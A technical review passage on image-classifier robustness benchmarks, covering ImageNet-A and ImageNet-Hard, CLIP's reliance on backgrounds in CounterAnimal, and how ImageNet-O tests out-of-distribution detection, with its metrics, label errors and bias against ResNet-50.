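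Enlarging every picture by the same amount and keeping only its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from near zero to 14.58%, without using the correct labels to choose the zoom for each picture. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, which was not used to select the images, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%. Many objects in ImageNet-A are therefore small and near the middle, and Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could improve its score by learning to zoom to the centre rather than by recognising unusual objects. CLIP did not benefit from the zoom, possibly because it needs some of the surroundings to identify an object.

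The researchers then searched ImageNet-A and six other test sets for pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong at all 324 zooms. They removed many with doubtful labels, and the remaining 10,980 make up ImageNet-Hard. They estimate that 14.7% of its labels are still faulty. A high rate is unsurprising, because mislabelled pictures tend to survive this kind of filter, which counts a model as wrong when it recognises the object.

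CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard, while ResNet-50 scores 14.74%. The best model in the study, an EfficientNet-L2 with 800-pixel input, reached 39%. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scores far higher than ResNet-50, so which images are hard depends on the model used to filter them.

### Cues that mislead CLIP

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, asked whether the same is true of backgrounds in particular. They gathered photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they picked the backgrounds on which a CLIP model did best and worst. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow, for example, but only 70.91% of those on grass. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with easy backgrounds and 5,926 with hard ones.

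They repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from easy to hard backgrounds.

| Model | Training data | Backgrounds chosen with CLIP | Backgrounds chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the CLIP set) | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
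| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50 (chose the ResNet-50 set) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features. The results for ImageNet models support this well, since all of them lose much more accuracy on the backgrounds that were hard for ResNet-50 than on those that were hard for a CLIP model. The CLIP results are weaker evidence, because the CLIP models in the table, apart from the one used to choose the backgrounds, lose about as much accuracy on either set. Some cues are therefore specific to models with particular training data, while others seem to mislead both kinds of model.

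The filter behind ImageNet-A may have removed cues that ImageNet models depend on and left others that help CLIP. This could explain part of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-A, though no one has measured how much.

CLIP's training method does not seem to prevent it from learning spurious cues. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures whose background colour usually matched the class, and it became no more robust than a model trained in the ordinary way. Better-filtered training data and larger networks reduced the drop on CounterAnimal, to 6.6 points for the best CLIP model the group tested.

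The hard photographs might also be harder for reasons other than the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. CLIP's gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that the background accounts for somewhat less than half of the gap. With AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the animal's outline as an extra input, the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2, but this is a weaker test because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

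Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to the background. Their method divides a picture into regions, blocks CLIP from using one region at a time, and measures how much the match with the class name weakens. They put background-driven errors at 6.23% for CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 7.26% for the hard ones. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguar and cheetah. These figures may be too low, because a background can change a close decision even when the animal has more influence on the answer. They also may not apply to ImageNet-A, because its classes were chosen to be hard to confuse.

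The same researchers used an image-editing model to give each of 1,650 ImageNet pictures 20 new backgrounds while keeping the object, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. Accuracy barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Strange scenes or editing flaws could explain part of the drop, but people rated how well the edits preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5 on average, according to the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*. CLIP evidently depends on backgrounds, even if they cause less of the accuracy gap in CounterAnimal than its paper claims. Researchers still use CounterAnimal to study background bias. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, uses it to test ways of editing a model's internal representations.

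CLIP also makes mistakes that come from language. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) broke CLIP's image vectors into thousands of simpler components and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to a wrong class. They found more than 220 failure cases. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", or compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". Others involved text in the picture or ordinary visual cues. A ResNet-50 trained on numbered classes cannot confuse the two meanings of "crane", because it never processes the class names.

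Dreyer and colleagues found, however, that classifying by class name (zero-shot) was more robust to visual cues than training a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors (linear probing). This fits the suggestion that spurious cues explain why PEcore G and SigLIP 2-g do worse on ImageNet-A with linear probing than zero-shot.

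## ImageNet-O and the detection of unfamiliar objects

Every image in ImageNet-A shows an object from one of the ImageNet-1K classes. Classifiers are also given images of objects outside the classes they were trained on. An ordinary classifier still assigns these images to a known class, because softmax always divides a total probability of one among the known classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input belongs to none of those classes, so that the system can refer the input to a person or give no answer.

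Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to test this, and knew of no earlier dataset of unfamiliar objects made for ImageNet classifiers. The photographs in ImageNet-O are much like ImageNet's but show objects from outside its classes, so a good classifier should have low confidence in whatever name it gives. ImageNet-A, by contrast, tests whether a classifier can still name objects from ImageNet's classes when the photographs change.

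### Construction

Researchers had usually taken unfamiliar images from datasets made for other purposes, such as collections of texture close-ups or scene photographs, or had generated noise and coloured blobs. These images differ from ImageNet's in many ways besides their subject, so a detector can pick some of them out from local pixel statistics without recognising any object.

ImageNet-O's pictures are closer to the known classes. For example, ImageNet-1K has a triceratops class, and ImageNet-O contains pictures of T-Rex. A detector therefore has to distinguish between two similar-looking dinosaurs.

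The candidate pictures came from ImageNet-22K, the much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. Its makers gathered all the pictures in the same way, so they should differ mainly in subject. Hendrycks and his co-authors removed everything belonging to the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept the pictures that it assigned to a known class with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. The unfamiliar subjects include the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun) and verdigris (the green coating on weathered copper).

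For comparison, they chose 200 ImageNet-1K classes as the familiar ones, a different set from the 200 in ImageNet-A. Of the 200 familiar classes, only 16 are animals, none of them dogs, and most of the others are tools, household objects and food.

### The anomaly score and its chance level

A detector gives each image x an anomaly score, which should be higher for unfamiliar images. The original experiments used the negative of the classifier's confidence:

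$$a(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

Suppose a detector flags every image whose score exceeds some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

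The chance level depends on the mix of images. The 200 familiar classes have 50 validation images each, or 10,000 in all, against 2,000 unfamiliar ones. A random score flags the same share q of both groups, so its precision at every threshold is

$$\frac{2{,}000\,q}{2{,}000\,q + 10{,}000\,q} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 16.67\%$$

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the AUPR of the same 27 models they had tested on ImageNet-A. The table shows some of these results, along with two for pre-trained networks.

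| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with a confidence branch | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on Places365 | 14.88% |
| AlexNet | 15.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.20% |
| Random scores | 16.67% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 21.86% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

Ten of the 27 models scored below chance. Flagging ResNet-50's least confident predictions would, on average, find slightly fewer unfamiliar images than picking at random. This can happen because the filter kept only unfamiliar images that had produced high confidence, while the familiar images include ordinary difficult ones that produce low confidence. A detector that ranked every unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one would score about 8.8%, so ResNet-50's confidence is nearly uninformative here rather than thoroughly reversed.

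Better architectures helped less on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. DeiT-base's score was more than a quarter of the way from chance to perfect on ImageNet-A, but only about a tenth of the way on ImageNet-O. The two scales are not equivalent, but Hendrycks and his co-authors also noted slower progress on ImageNet-O.

### Other detectors

Three alternatives to plain confidence did not help much either. Adding a branch to estimate confidence lowered AUPR by about two points. Training ResNet-50 to predict image rotations as a second task left AUPR at 16.2%.

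MaxLogit uses the highest raw score z instead of the highest probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it discards their overall level, which might carry information about familiarity. MaxLogit raised ResNeXt-101's result from 20.5% to 20.6% but lowered DenseNet-121's from 16.1% to 15.8%, and it was slightly worse across more than ten models.

The group left out two other methods. Outlier Exposure trains a network on extra, unfamiliar images, but its developers had not got it to work on ImageNet-1K at the usual resolution. ODIN requires researchers to tune its settings on unfamiliar images, which gives it an advantage that a detector would not have in practice.

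*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by different methods, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection at first improved with classification accuracy, but it declined once advanced training methods pushed accuracy above the baseline. The best detector depended on how the network had been trained, which suggests that no detector suits every network.

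### Training on ImageNet-21K

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's AUPR by more than five points, but this result is compromised because the training data overlapped with the test images. ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-22K are essentially the same collection. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gave the gain less weight. They advised others to train only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, because training on the larger collection would make the test trivial.

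The test does not always become trivial, since their own result of 21.86% is still close to chance. A network with an output for T-Rex could label a T-Rex correctly, but fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K replaces such outputs with the 1,000 known classes. The confidence score may then reflect little of what the network learned about other objects.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives a clear example of this from NINCO, a set of 5,879 unfamiliar pictures that were inspected one by one. A transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with the known class "sea lion", as familiar. Yet a transformer that kept its ImageNet-21K outputs identified 92% of them as fur seals.

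They also compared NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K with classes that do not. Pre-training did not help substantially more on the classes that appear, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from better features in general. This is only partly reassuring about ImageNet-O, because ImageNet-21K contains the actual ImageNet-O images and not only their classes.

### Newer measures and scores

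Recent studies mostly report two other measures. Both use a score s that is higher for images that seem familiar. For the first, FPR@95, one sets a threshold t that 95% of the familiar images pass and counts how many of the n unfamiliar images pass as well:

$$\mathrm{FPR@95} = \frac{\#\{i : s(x_i) \ge t\}}{n}$$

Lower is better, and random scores give 95%. The second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random scores give 50%.

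In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. Their best result on ImageNet-O was an FPR@95 of 18.0% and an AUROC of 95.8%. Neither figure can be compared with the AUPR of 24.8% from 2021, because AUPR depends on the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar images, while FPR@95 and AUROC do not. They also treated all 1,000 classes as familiar and used 48,365 familiar images. With that mix, random scores would have an AUPR of about 4% instead of 16.67%.

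Even two AUPR figures may not be comparable. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports about 99% on ImageNet-O, but this apparently measures how well the score finds familiar images. Because familiar images far outnumber unfamiliar ones, random scores would reach about 96% on that measure.

The classifier behind the 18.0% is EVA02-L, a transformer that trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, so the original warning applies to it. Its detector, Mahalanobis++, does not use the output probabilities. It takes the network's late-layer features h for an image, scales them to unit length and measures how far they lie from the nearest class mean μ, allowing for how the features normally vary (the covariance matrix Σ):

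$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

This may preserve more of what the network learned from ImageNet-21K than confidence does. The 18.0% is slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of the 21 detectors after seeing the results on each test set.

### Known objects in the test set

Some ImageNet-O images show objects from ImageNet-1K classes, although the dataset is meant to contain only unfamiliar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 randomly chosen images and, leaving aside unclear cases, found such objects in 20.2%. Some classes in the larger collection overlap in meaning with ImageNet-1K classes, as "pickle" does with "cucumber" and "analytical balance" with "scale". Other images have an object from an ImageNet-1K class in the background.

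Other test sets had the same problem, often to a greater degree. The share was 59.5% in a popular set of scenes, and ImageNet-O had the lowest share of the five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. Selecting images by hand may have lowered ImageNet-O's share, but the filter tended to raise it, because a classifier is likely to place a cucumber labelled "pickle" in a known class with high confidence. The 20.2% may overstate the problem for the original experiments, which treated only 200 classes as familiar, although those 200 include both cucumber and scale.

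Such pictures penalise better models. Bitterwolf and his co-authors give the example of a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counts as an error because the picture is supposed to be unfamiliar, while ResNet-50's low-confidence guess of "squirrel monkey" counts as a success.

When Rozumnyi and colleagues used only the 309 pictures that passed this inspection, EVA02-L's FPR@95 fell from 18.0% to 12.3%. By a rough calculation, nearly half of its apparent errors on the full set were on pictures that show a known object or are too unclear to judge.

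### Bias against ResNet-50 and its confidence

The selection may also make ResNet-50 look worse than it is. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, found that every other model they tested did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, and many did quite well. They concluded that the dataset does not reflect a model's true ability, because its makers judged difficulty by one network and one score. Their alternative selects test classes separately for each model and detector, but Bitterwolf's group found known objects in 38.2% of the pictures they sampled from it.

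Results from Rozumnyi's group can be used to check how large the bias is. ImageNet-OOD also consists of pictures from ImageNet-21K, but its makers removed pictures of known objects and did not filter the rest against ResNet-50. The table gives the FPR@95 of the best detector for each classifier and test set.

| Classifier | Trained on ImageNet-21K labels | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
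|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 69.2% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 38.4% | 36.5% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 32.8% | 35.5% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 31.9% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | No | 30.6% | 40.7% | 68.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | No | 30.6% | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Yes | 22.7% | 25.7% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 18.0% | 18.8% | 65.0% |

ResNet-50 does five points worse on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-OOD, whereas six of the other seven classifiers do better on ImageNet-O. This is consistent with ImageNet-O being biased against ResNet-50, but the bias explains little of the gap between ResNet-50 and the other classifiers, because ResNet-50 trails each of them by more than 20 points on ImageNet-OOD too. The bias would probably be larger with plain confidence, the score used to filter the images.

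Detectors that don't use confidence can do better than those that do, even on pictures that weren't selected by confidence. On NINCO, which is such a set, ResNet-50's confidence wrongly accepted 72.4% of the unfamiliar pictures, while a detector that compares features with class averages accepted 62.1%. ImageNet-O could exaggerate this advantage because its pictures were chosen to defeat confidence.

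### Errors in ImageNet as a harder test

The last column of the table comes from Fi-ImageNet-1k, a new dataset that Rozumnyi and colleagues built by searching ImageNet-1K's own validation images for unfamiliar objects. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators studied each of the 2,597 using a language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes. They kept 655 images whose true subject they agreed on, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

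EVA02-L wrongly accepts 65.0% of these images, compared with 18.0% on ImageNet-O, partly because ordinary people had already mistaken them for a known class when ImageNet was built. More than half show a close relative of the originally labeled class, such as another breed or another species of the same genus. Accepting them is a less glaring error than classifying a picture of the sun as a jellyfish. Similar mistakes in the training labels may also have taught the classifiers to accept such objects.

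### Models without ImageNet-21K labels

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, and Rozumnyi's group fitted only a final layer to ImageNet-1K. Both models reach 30.6% on ImageNet-O, so a model can do far better than ResNet-50 without training on ImageNet-21K's labels. However, the huge training collections of DINOv2 and DINOv3 may have included some of the test pictures.

CLIP does much worse when it is given only the names of the familiar classes. Liang and colleagues tested a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 with several detectors. With the softmax score, it wrongly accepted 75.85% of ImageNet-O images as familiar, with an AUROC of 79.52%. Their own detector, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the next highest raw scores from the highest one. A version that adapts how many scores are averaged had an error rate of 71.95% and an AUROC of 81.45%. With only 100 familiar classes, LogitGap's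 error rate fell to 43.65%, presumably because there were fewer names that an unfamiliar object might fit.

Models of this kind can also compare a picture with the names of things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with eight models, counting a picture as unfamiliar if it matched the additional names too well. Using the softmax score, the models wrongly accepted 60.8% of ImageNet-O pictures on average. Adding names from a dictionary database and a language model lowered this to 47.6%, and adding the true names of the unfamiliar objects lowered it to 19.0%. The models can distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but only if someone supplies the right names in advance.
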